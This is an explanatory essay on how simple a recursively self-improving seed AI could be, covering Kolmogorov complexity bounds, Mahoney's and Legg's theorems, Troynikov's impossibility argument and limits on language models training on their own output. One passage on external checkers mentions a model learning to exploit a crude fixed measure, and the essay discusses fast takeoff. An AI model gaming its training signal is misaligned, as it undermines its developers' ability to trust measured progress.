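# How complex must a self-improving AI be at the start, and could a fast takeoff begin below human-level intelligence?

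## What does the question ask, and what does "complexity" mean in it?

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself and also gets better at making further improvements. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist best known for his work on data compression, asked the AGI mailing list (a forum for people who hope to build artificial general intelligence) what the simplest system capable of this would be. The system did not have to match human intelligence. Mahoney wanted to know how much time, memory and algorithmic complexity it would need. Algorithmic complexity is a measure of how long a program has to be.

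He tentatively suggested that the lower bound might be the complexity of the underlying hardware or programming language, plus a model of the environment. He could not say how complex that model would have to be. He wondered whether understanding software takes as much knowledge as a model of human language, which he put at 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes), or whether a simpler program could make up for missing knowledge with brute-force computation.

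In the 1960s, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would build a better one, which would build a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument starts with a machine above human level, while Mahoney's question is how low the process could begin and how little code it would take. A seed program is the code such a system starts with, before it learns or rewrites anything. Many writers use Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "seed AI", and LessWrong's entry on *Seed AI* describes a program that starts well below human intelligence and improves through many rewrites.

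A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability, or from below it, to far above it within days to months. The singularity is the point at which self-improving machines far exceed human ability. *From AGI to ASI*, a long Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes this meaning from a stricter mathematical one. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the quantity. If x grows at the rate x², for example, it reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. No physical system reaches infinity, and most people who use the word do not mean it in this sense.

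### What counts as recursive

The question is about recursive self-improvement, which requires more than the self-modification and self-improvement that some software already does. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, treats these as three levels. At the lowest, self-modification, a program rewrites its code without getting any better, for instance to prevent reverse-engineering. At the second, self-improvement, a program tunes itself against a fixed measure, as a genetic algorithm does when it evolves better settings for a known task, and the returns shrink as the easy gains run out. At the highest, recursive self-improvement, each version of the system must be better at making improvements than the last, and may replace the original algorithm entirely, more than once.

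Yampolskiy's example of a process that fails to reach the top level is a compiler, here a program that makes source code run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent, the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more the gain is zero. The figures are illustrative (he takes the case from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen). The process would stall because a compiler applies a fixed set of tricks. After two passes it would apply them about 24 per cent faster, but it would be no better at finding speedups.

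Adding hardware does not qualify either. A system that buys more memory of the kind it already has will perform better, but it will not be better at improving itself. Yampolskiy writes that to qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reduces the distinction to whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Many systems that rewrite parts of themselves fail this test, because the outer rules for proposing, choosing and judging changes stay as the programmers wrote them.

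AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" more broadly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, a stage the company says it has not reached. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats the automation of AI research as progress towards it, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the improver to be a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than one program, so long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. This broader usage is a reasonable way to describe what is happening in the laboratories, but it makes Mahoney's question harder to pose because nobody can measure a company's length in bits. On the narrower sense, *Self-Referential Introspection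 in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews the published systems and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached Yampolskiy's top level.

### Measuring a program's length

"Complexity" in Mahoney's question has an exact meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, whatever time the program takes. In symbols,

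K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p and U is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. For a predictor, which answers inputs instead of printing one fixed string, the corresponding number is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function.

A program that prints a string of a million zeros needs a short loop and the number 1,000,000, which fits in 20 bits. Doubling the length of the string adds about one bit to the program. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so its program has to contain the record itself plus an instruction to print it, and K(x) is about a million bits. Exceptions are rare because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible records has a program more than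 ten bits shorter than itself.

The definition depends on the choice of U, but only up to a point. Suppose someone has a short program for x on machine U and wants to run it on machine V. It is enough to put in front of it an interpreter, a program for V that imitates U. The interpreter has some fixed length c, whatever x may be, and so

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

The same holds in the other direction, with a different constant. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Andrei Kolmogorov's 1965 view that complexity values from reasonable machines should differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which is negligible compared with the text of *War and Peace*. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) likens the choice of machine to choosing the zero of a temperature scale.

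That comparison is fair for a long novel but may not be for a seed program, which might itself be only a few hundred bits long. The uncertainty would then be as large as the thing being measured. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) stresses that the theorem also puts no upper limit on c. An engineer could in principle build a computer with a one-bit instruction that means "run the self-improver". The seed program would then be one bit long, with all the complexity moved into the hardware. Mahoney's guess avoids this problem by including the hardware or the language in the total. Any figure for the smallest possible seed has to be stated together with the machine it runs on, and that machine has to be simple too.

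No program can compute K(x) for every x. Finding a short program for x gives an upper bound on K(x), but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists. The search for a minimal seed has the same problem. One working example would show that the minimum is no larger than that example, but a lower bound needs a theorem, such as Shane Legg's result that predicting complex sequences requires a complex predictor.

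### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A self-improving system needs computing time as well as a program of sufficient length. It may also need outside information, meaning data, test results, random bits or human judgement that enter after it starts. Its ability is what it can do as a result. An argument that confuses any of these with another can look like a proof but establish nothing.

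*A short program can be slow.* Yampolskiy describes a brute-force self-improver that considers every possible string of source code up to some size and adopts one that is provably an improvement. The instructions for this fit on a page, and the search will eventually find an improvement if both the improvement and a proof of it exist within the size limit. But there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, far more than any computer could ever try. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of a program and ignores its running time. Leonid Levin proposed a variant that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so running for a trillion steps adds about 40 bits. Even this variant gives running time little weight, since doubling it adds only one bit.

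*A short program can become capable.* AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Genewein and colleagues note that its code stayed fixed throughout. The skill it gained in training was stored in a neural network far larger than the training code. By Yampolskiy's standard this is not recursive self-improvement, because AlphaZero never changed how it learned. But it shows that a program's initial length is a poor guide to its later ability.

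A short program can also be useless, like the one that prints a million zeros. Greater length doesn't guarantee usefulness either, since the coin-toss record takes a million bits to specify and can do nothing. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* warns that the fastest way to raise an organism's Kolmogorov complexity is to make millions of random changes to it, which would almost certainly kill it. Changes made for a purpose add less complexity, because a description of the purpose can replace a list of the changes.

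Part of the confusion arises because complexity also appears in a well-known definition of ability. The Legg-Hutter score rates an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. The formula uses the complexity of the tasks and does not include the agent's own length.

Outside information is the quantity people most often overlook. *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a LessWrong post about this mix-up, gives three useful examples. An AI that has the axioms of mathematics needs only computing time to derive the theorems it doesn't yet have, because they already follow from the axioms. But it can't work out how an unseen coin has landed, however long it thinks. And an AI that hasn't watched the 100,000 years of video on YouTube could learn from them without anyone lengthening its original code. Mahoney showed, in a formal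 model of his own, that the complexity of a program sealed off from the world can hardly grow. Such a result limits what the program can know about things like the coin and the videos, but it doesn't prevent the program from deriving theorems.

### Two unknowns

Yampolskiy ended his 2015 survey with a list of open problems, two of which are the subject here: how intelligent a system must be to begin improving itself recursively, and how small the seed program can be. He repeated both in a shorter paper that year, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*.

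He speculated that the threshold for intelligence is about human level, but said that a sub-human system could not be ruled out. He also gave an argument for a higher threshold, which is that human programmers have access to their own source code, their DNA, and do not understand how it produces their intelligence, let alone how to improve it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because humans are hard to edit, take decades to test, and came from a process that no one designed to be readable, whereas software can copy itself, change one line and run the result the same afternoon. The suspicion that some threshold exists is much older. John von Neumann held that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves.

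His one suggestion about size was that a brute-force search might find the smallest seed, the "minimal genome", if it turned out to be very small. Every extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so the chance of finding it this way falls quickly as the seed gets longer.

These are separate questions, because a small program isn't necessarily a stupid one. Suppose someone proved that a seed of 1,000 bits exists. That seed might be a blind search that does nothing of interest for longer than the age of the universe, or a learner that needs a library before it can improve a line of its own code. Either might have to reach human level before each improvement helped it make the next, so the proof wouldn't show whether a fast takeoff could begin below that level.

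Even if someone showed that self-improvement cannot start below human level, we still would not know how long the seed's code must be. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to build a machine like a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then to educate it. If he was right, a short program could reach human level by learning. But if much of what a competent adult can do depends on structure that evolution built in, the code might have to be very long to reach the same threshold.

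If a system must be able to improve itself from its first moment, with no time to search and nothing to learn from, its code must already contain the knowledge that self-improvement requires. In this one special case the two questions are connected, because the minimum intelligence would set a minimum length for the code.

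## Can a program write a program more intelligent than itself?

A short theorem limits how complex a program's output can be, and several writers have used it to argue that no program can write a more intelligent one. Suppose a program p runs without any input and outputs the code of another program, q. Anyone who has a description of p then also has a description of q, namely "run p and keep what it prints". The extra instruction has a fixed length c, whatever p and q are, so

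K(q) ≤ K(p) + c.

If p reads an input x before it writes q, the description has to include x:

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c.

A closed system is a program that receives no data or random bits from outside after it starts, so the first, tighter inequality applies to it.

The constant c allows a program to write one slightly more complex than itself, and some programs do. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, McCabe (2008) responds to an example of recursive self-improvement (RSI) by Peter de Blanc, in which a machine prints a copy of itself with the model number increased by one. Its descendants are all different, so there are infinitely many of them, but only finitely many programs are as simple as the first machine. Sooner or later, some machine in the line must print one more complex than itself.

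### Mahoney's model

Mahoney worked out a formal model of the process in 2008. In it, a million generations add far fewer than a million times c bits, the total they could reach if every generation added c bits.

In Yampolskiy's definitions, a goal is a function G that assigns a score to every possible output. P(t) is the output of program P when it is given t steps to run, or 0 if P has not finished by then. P has the goal G if extra time never lowers its score and enough extra time always raises it. Program Q improves on P if both have the goal and Q scores higher at some running time, subject to a condition on how the two compare later. The special input −1 makes a program print its successor, so P₁(−1) is P₂, P₂(−1) is P₃, and so on. P₁ is recursively self-improving if this sequence never ends and each program in it improves on the one before.

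A very simple program, de Blanc's machine with a score added, can meet this definition. The score is the number that the program prints, and version i prints i times its time limit. On the input −1, version i prints its own code with i replaced by i + 1. The scores keep rising forever, but no version is more intelligent than the last.

Every version in such a sequence has a short description: "start with P₁ and keep taking the successor until you reach number n". Only the number n differs from one version to the next, and writing it takes about log₂ n bits. So

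K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + O(log n),

where O(log n) means no more than some fixed multiple of log n. For n = 1,000,000, the number itself takes 20 bits. The description also has to mark where the number ends, and a standard code that does so uses 28 bits in all. After a million rewrites, then, the program can be about 28 bits more complex than the original, plus the fixed instruction. That is less than four characters of text.

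Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge, which is right only if "knowledge" means information that the original program did not already imply. He mentions Mahoney's result beside a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which self-improvement brings only logarithmic returns, but Yudkowsky's logarithm describes gains in ability, while Mahoney's describes the length of a program.

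Mahoney deliberately excluded outside information from his model. On the mailing list, Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that a program that rewrites itself is no different in principle from one that changes its data. Mahoney, who had called his own example program "rather trivial", agreed. He said that under his definitions, self-improvement was the same as having a goal and producing better output when given longer to run. He wanted the term to cover only improvement that uses no information beyond what was available at the start, so he excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. His logarithmic limit therefore doesn't apply to how today's AI systems acquire most of their knowledge.

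### The argument that self-improvement is impossible

Anton Troynikov, a software entrepreneur, used the bound to argue on Twitter that a program cannot write one more intelligent than itself. He measured intelligence by how well a program predicts, and assumed that a more intelligent program must be more complex. Suppose p₁ writes a more intelligent program, p₂. By his assumption, K(p₂) is greater than K(p₁). But p₁ prints p₂, which makes p₁ a description of p₂, so K(p₂) cannot be greater than K(p₁), ignoring the constant. He concluded from this contradiction that p₁ could not have written p₂.

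Yampolskiy offers an informal proof that does not rely on complexity. Suppose that a program R₁ cannot solve some problem X. If R₁ rewrites itself and the new version solves X, then the rewriting was part of R₁'s way of solving X, so R₁ could solve X, which contradicts the assumption. He concludes that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the one it produces.

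That proof relies on two meanings of "can solve". A program that will solve X after rewriting itself for a year can't solve X today. The proof is valid if "can" includes everything the program would ever do given unlimited time. But in that sense, a mathematician who spends a year alone working out a new method is no better at mathematics afterwards. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this kind of reasoning to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a formidable physicist.

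Troynikov's argument fails at a different point, because a better predictor is often simpler. A table of a thousand measured positions of a thrown ball takes far more bits than the equation for its path, and the equation predicts better. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, the LessWrong reply to Troynikov, applies this to reasoners in general. An ideal reasoner, which starts with a simple rule for weighing hypotheses and updates on the evidence, has a short description, while a flawed reasoner may need a much longer one that specifies all its mistakes.

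A more careful version of the premise is true. Suppose p₁ is the shortest program that predicts as well as it does. Any better predictor also predicts at least as well as p₁, so it can't be shorter than p₁, and if it needs more than c extra bits, p₁ can't write it. But a seed program written by people would almost certainly not be the shortest that predicts as well as it does, and they couldn't prove it if it were, because K is uncomputable. A program that is longer than necessary can write a better successor that is no more complex. Shane Legg's theorem ties prediction exactly to complexity, but only for predictors that must eventually succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity.

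### How much a short program can contain

Yudkowsky accepts the bound but denies that it limits intelligence. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, by Kolmogorov's measure it is no more complex than the program that produced it. He then imagines a program of about 400 bits that computes a whole universe, in which life evolves, invents science and builds a civilization that spans galaxies. By the same measure, the civilization and everything it has learned have a complexity of only about 400 bits.

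A single inhabitant would be far more complex than the whole universe, because a description of that person has to include their location. Similarly, Mahoney's endless sequence of programs, taken together, is hardly more complex than P₁, and the extra log₂ n bits only specify one program's position in it.

Yudkowsky's figure of 400 bits is a guess that starts from the idea that the laws of our universe might fit on a sheet of paper. Nobody could ever run the program. But if simple laws can give rise to intelligent life, as they seem to have done in our universe, a closed system can come to contain minds far more capable than anything in its starting code.

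Some versions of the impossibility argument appeal to the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No solver can do this for all programs much more complex than itself. Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't follow that a system which takes in more complexity from outside will solve more cases. The theorem sets only an upper limit, most programs are far below it, and taking in random bits raises a system's limit without helping it solve anything new. He also doesn't think observation helps much with pure mathematics, because a closed system with enough memory could simulate every observation it might make, along with its own reaction. He accepts that a closed system should not be able to work out the 100th Busy Beaver number, which is the most that a halting machine with 100 internal states can do before it stops, but an AI could be far above human level without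 coming close to that limit.

Lu (2026), in *The Computational Boundary of Inference*, proves a modern relative of the halting-problem argument. Lu starts with a fixed source of answers, A, which logicians call an oracle. C(A) is the set of all yes-or-no problems that some program can solve if it may consult A. A self-modifying system has a rule F, itself computable with A's help, that turns each version of its code into the next:

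e_{s+1} = F(e_s).

Lu proves that no version solves a problem outside C(A). Every version is a program that consults A, and C(A) contains every problem that such programs can solve. In particular, no version can solve A′, the halting problem for programs that consult A.

A system can solve more problems if it may keep revising its answers. For example, when asked whether a certain program ever stops, it can answer "no", start running the program, and change its answer to "yes" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once and always settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when a "no" is final. By the limit lemma, a classical theorem, the problems a system can solve with answers that eventually settle are exactly those a program could solve with A′ as its oracle.

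In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu take Lu's theorem to rule out the "qualitative capability jump" that accounts of self-improvement assume. The theorem does so only if "qualitative" means moving to a higher layer, which is an unusual sense of the word. A program that plays random legal chess moves and one that plays perfectly are both in the lowest layer, which needs no oracle. So is any superintelligence that runs on an ordinary computer and draws on nothing uncomputable. Lu states that being in a layer does not limit a program's speed, memory or length, and that a system may improve dramatically without leaving its layer. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026), which combines Lu's theorem with limits on verification and on information, also warns against reading the result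 as "capability cannot grow".

A later version of Lu's paper includes an experiment on improvement within a layer. Programs learned by asking a teacher questions, and some could revise the order of their questions. These self-revising programs adapted when the mix of problems changed. But a standard method that never revised itself covered 53 per cent of the problems, compared with their 50 per cent, and examined about a sixty-fifth as many samples. So although the theorem allows a program to rewrite itself, a good fixed algorithm may be the better choice.

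### What a learner with limited time can gain

None of these theorems takes running time into account. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* notes that most people would call it self-improvement if a program found a faster program that makes the same inferences, even though the new program need not be more complex. McCabe similarly points out that a billion computers are barely more complex than one but can do far more. Likewise, the descriptions of AlphaZero after one game of practice and after a million games differ only in the number of games, which takes about 20 bits to specify.

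Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that includes running time. They begin with the puzzle of where the megabytes of information in AlphaZero's network came from, given its short code. For a body of data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. They choose the one that minimises

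|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which is the structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to that learner.

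Both quantities can grow through computation alone. Finzi and colleagues prove this for the random part using pseudorandom generators, which are deterministic programs that stretch a short random key into a long string. If the key has k bits and the string has n, the string's Kolmogorov complexity is little more than k. But no fast program can tell the string from true randomness, so to a learner with limited time it contains nearly n bits of unpredictable information. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as most modern cryptography does.

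The experiment on structure matters more here, because random-looking bits are not knowledge. The researchers used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule updates each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models learned the pattern almost at once and then had nothing more to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as training continued and absorbed far more structure. The models learned very different amounts from the three rules, even though the rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

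This explains how a closed system can learn, since a learner with limited time can gain new structure by computing. The theory behind the structural part is still limited. Finzi and colleagues prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, and the evidence for larger amounts comes from measurements on neural networks. They also caution that the structure a model absorbs may be of no use for a particular task.

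### What a program has to observe

Troynikov was right that some facts can't be deduced. In the second inequality, K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c, K(x) is the most that observation can add. A one-megabyte photograph can carry up to eight million bits, and Mahoney's closed sequence would need something like 2^8,000,000 rewrites before its bound allowed that large an increase. McCabe thought this made the question moot, since the input to any real device is hugely complex.

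How much observation a system needs depends on its task. Chess requires only the rules, but designing a drug requires data on how human bodies respond. A system that lacks this data cannot get it just by writing a more intelligent successor, because the successor hasn't seen the data either.

### Language models that learn from their own output

Hector Zenil, who works on algorithmic information at King's College London, has tried to prove a similar limit for language models. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, writes P for the distribution of authentic data, such as human text, and Qₜ for the distribution of what model number t produces. The next model trains on the mixture

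P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ,

where αₜ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. Training selects the model whose distribution is closest to a finite sample of this mixture. The measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which underlies the standard way of training language models.

If αₜ is zero, the models lose variety. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 10,000 of the items a model writes, and the next model trains on a sample of 10,000 of these items. The phrase has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. If it doesn't appear, a model that matches the sample exactly will never write it, so it can't appear in later training data either. Zenil argues that the entropy of the models, a measure of their variety, falls on average with every round.

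The models also drift, because each round adds a small random error to the average of their output. Authentic data would pull the average back, but without it the errors accumulate like the steps of a random walk. Zenil finds that this happens even if αₜ starts high, as long as it shrinks towards zero.

A steady supply of authentic data prevents both problems in the ideal case. If the share of authentic data, αₜ, never falls below some positive level and the models can represent any distribution, they converge on the authentic data's distribution, P. With a constant 10 per cent of authentic data, the weight of the first model's distribution falls to 90 per cent after one round and to about half a per cent after fifty.

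Zenil's conclusion depends on the share of outside data going to zero, on finite samples, and on training that only matches the distribution of its data. He argues that predictions of a fully autonomous singularity assume the first condition. A system could still avoid the conclusion in other ways. The drift argument assumes that errors are about the same size in each round. If the system doubled its sample each round, the errors would shrink and the total drift would be limited. A more practical approach is to train only on outputs that pass some test. Discarding wrong answers also reduces variety, but it makes the model better.

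Even the favourable case isn't self-improvement in the strong sense, because models that converge on P end up writing like the people who supplied the data. The mathematics describes how well a model preserves a distribution, so it doesn't by itself show whether another kind of training could take a model beyond that distribution.

### Do tests and proof checkers count as outside information?

The answer depends on what counts as part of the system. Zenil counts feedback from an environment, simulation results, and outputs approved by an external checker as outside information, so his theorem does not cover AlphaZero, which learns from the rules of its games. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, however, a proof checker adds almost no information, because it is a fixed program whose code determines every verdict it will ever give. If the programmers include the checker in the seed, the system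 can learn from its verdicts on a billion proofs and still be closed by this measure.

Software tests only partly depend on outside information. Whether a piece of code sorts a list correctly follows from the code. People usually specify what the code should do, and their specification adds as many bits as it takes to write down. Someone or something has to measure how fast the code runs on a particular chip, or whether customers like the result.

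A system can therefore have what Zenil calls an external signal without any people or sensors. This fits Tom Schaul's argument, described by Chen and colleagues, that an agent in a closed system can master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity.

Zenil replies that perfect checkers exist only in formal settings such as games. For open-ended work with language or the physical world, developers often use another trained model as the judge, and this judge may degrade along with the model it is judging. If they use a crude fixed measure instead, the model learns to exploit it. The survey by Chen and colleagues gives this objection some support. They rank checkers from formal verifiers at the top to a system's assessment of itself at the bottom, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked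 checkers.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program, not even a perfect formal checker, can certify for every system and every proposed change whether the change is an improvement. The proof is similar to that of Rice's theorem, which says that no program can answer a non-trivial question about behaviour correctly for all programs. Guarantees are possible if the system considers a finite set of proposals and spends a limited time on each. In practice, a system can also reject any change it can't assess, though it will then miss some good ones. An outside judge avoids part of the problem, but *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the system then stays dependent on that judge.

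Nobody knows how much outside signal a self-improving system needs. In Zenil's model, a share of outside signal that shrinks to zero is too little, but in the ideal case any constant share above zero is enough, however small. Real systems have finite capacity and imperfect checkers, and Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the minimum rate of outside signal that such systems need to keep improving.

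## How complex must a general predictor be?

The closest thing to a proved lower bound on the length of a seed program is a theorem about prediction. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asks how short a program can be if it must predict a wide range of sequences. This matters for self-improvement because a system that chooses between changes to itself must predict their effects. Legg makes the same point about any agent that learns to act for reward.

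A computable sequence, in Legg's setting, is an endless series of 0s and 1s that some program writes out. Its complexity K(ω) is the length of the shortest program that does so. A predictor p is a program that reads the symbols so far and always returns a guess at the next one. It learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it, which means that for some number m,

p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

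Nobody has to know what m is. The predictor may use any amount of time and memory for each guess and read as much of the sequence as it needs. A proof that short predictors fail even under these conditions also applies to any real machine.

Every computable sequence has a predictor that runs the shortest program for the sequence to find the next symbol. This predictor is only a constant longer than that program, but it is useless for any other sequence.

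A short predictor can also learn sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a record of a million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s and followed by endless zeros, has a complexity of about a million bits. A program that always predicts 0 makes about half a million errors on this sequence and then never makes another. A slightly longer program that looks for repetition can learn any sequence that repeats one string forever, however random that string is. These cases raise the hope that some short, clever predictor could learn everything.

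### Every predictor fails on a simple sequence

Legg rules this out with a diagonal argument. Given any predictor p, ask for its first guess and write down the opposite symbol. Show p that symbol, ask for its next guess, write down the opposite again, and continue forever. The predictor is wrong every time. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of p and a short instruction to flip each guess, so

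K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p.

Take a predictor that guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie.

| Symbols so far | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 10101 | 1 | 0 |

The majority rule fails on 101010…, which a child could continue. A different rule, "guess the opposite of the last symbol, and start with 0", learns this sequence after one error. But that rule fails forever on 111111…, which the majority rule learns after one error.

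A natural fix is to follow whichever of the two rules has made fewer errors so far, using the majority rule to break ties. The combined predictor learns both sequences, but it fails on one that starts 100111. At every step of that sequence, the rule with the better record makes another error, so both rules make errors without limit. Legg applies the same construction to all predictors shorter than n bits at once. This produces a single sequence that none of them can learn, although a program of about n bits generates it.

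Letting the predictor guess at random does not help much. The program that writes the sequence can estimate the predictor's probabilities and choose the less likely symbol, which keeps the predictor's success rate at about 50%.

*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) discusses an older version of the argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam took Carnap to be searching for a universal learning machine. Legg added a measure of how complex the sequence that a predictor fails to predict has to be.

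### The lower bound and a predictor that nearly meets it

Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The diagonal sequence for p can't be one of these, so its complexity is greater than n. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c. Therefore

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

Legg also shows that the bound is nearly exact, by describing a predictor only slightly longer than n bits. The predictor contains one number, h, which is how many programs of length n or less write symbols forever rather than stopping or getting stuck. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of length n or less, so h fits in n + 1 bits. To guess symbol k + 1, the predictor runs all these programs in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 symbols. From those h programs, it picks the first, in a fixed order, whose first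 k symbols match the sequence so far, and copies its next symbol.

At first, the h programs may include some that will get stuck later. Eventually only programs that write forever get far enough to be included, and the observed symbols eliminate those that generate a different sequence. Storing h takes at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000 that is about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the code.

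Much of the predictor has to be there from the start because it needs h, which it can't learn from the sequence, however long it observes. A program that has written nothing for a long time may be stuck or only slow, and without h the predictor can't determine when to stop waiting for it. In effect, h is a compressed solution to the halting problem for short programs.

### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

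Such predictors exist for every n, but Legg proves that beyond some value of n, mathematicians can't prove that any particular program is one of them. The proof starts with any consistent system of axioms that can express the statement "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". A program s goes through all possible proofs in order, looking for one that proves this statement for any p. If it finds one, it prints p and stops.

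The code of s consists of a fixed part and the number n, so its length is a constant plus O(log n) bits. If s ever printed a program p, the complexity of p would be no greater than that, up to another constant. But p would also have to satisfy the lower bound of n − c, which is impossible when n is large. If n is a million, for example, writing it down takes only a few dozen bits, while the lower bound is close to a million bits. So there is no proof for s to find. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine. The argument follows Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which also depends on the length of a program that searches for proofs.

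Legg concludes that very powerful predictors can't be discovered mathematically, and that at some point their development must become mainly experimental. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the theorem. For each n, the construction with h gives a finite list of candidates, one for every possible value of h. Legg's proof guarantees that the list includes a correct one, but mathematicians can't prove which it is. For n = 1,000 the list has about 10³⁰¹ entries, so the guarantee is of no practical use. Experiments couldn't establish which candidate is correct either, since a predictor that has been right a billion times may still go wrong later.

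The theorem also does not rule out proofs of narrower abilities, such as learning every sequence that a program can generate within a certain time. General tests of learning methods have limits too. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves that for several standard definitions of learning, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a machine-learning model can succeed, and that in some cases the answer can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

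### What this means for a seed program

On a machine where the constant c is small, a seed of 1,000 bits can't learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to 2,000 bits. The theorem allows the predictor unlimited data from the sequence, so the seed can't overcome this limit by learning from more data.

The seed also cannot exceed this limit by rewriting itself, because the whole process, including every rewrite, is still one rule for making a guess from past symbols, and the original code specifies that rule. Only outside information could raise the limit, for example if someone gave the seed the value of h.

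The theorem is much less restrictive in practice because it requires success on every sequence up to a given complexity, including some that no physical process is likely to produce. Legg proves that a single predictor of fixed length can learn any sequence, however complex, if some program writes its nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps for all sufficiently large n. After reading n symbols, this predictor runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those whose output matches the symbols so far, and uses the first of them in a fixed order to predict the next symbol. If the sequence comes from a program a million bits long, the predictor can find that program only after reading a million symbols.

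Any sequence that needs a complex predictor is therefore extremely slow to compute. It must keep having symbols that take at least 2ⁿ steps to compute, where n is the symbol's position. If the 300th symbol is one of them, it takes at least about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Legg notes that 2ⁿ could be replaced with a limit that grows even faster, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Lenore and Manuel Blum proved a general version of this connection in 1975, which Belot cites in *Mechanical Turkeys*. A single program can generate every sequence in a family, possibly along with others, exactly when some common time limit covers the whole family.

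A useful mind has to deal with one structured world, not predict every sequence that a program of a certain length could generate. If the world behaves like a computable process that isn't absurdly slow, the theorem requires only that a seed have some fixed minimum length, however complex the world is. The fixed-length predictor shows that such a length is enough in principle, but it could never run on a real computer, because after only 100 symbols it would need up to 10⁶¹ steps to make its next guess.

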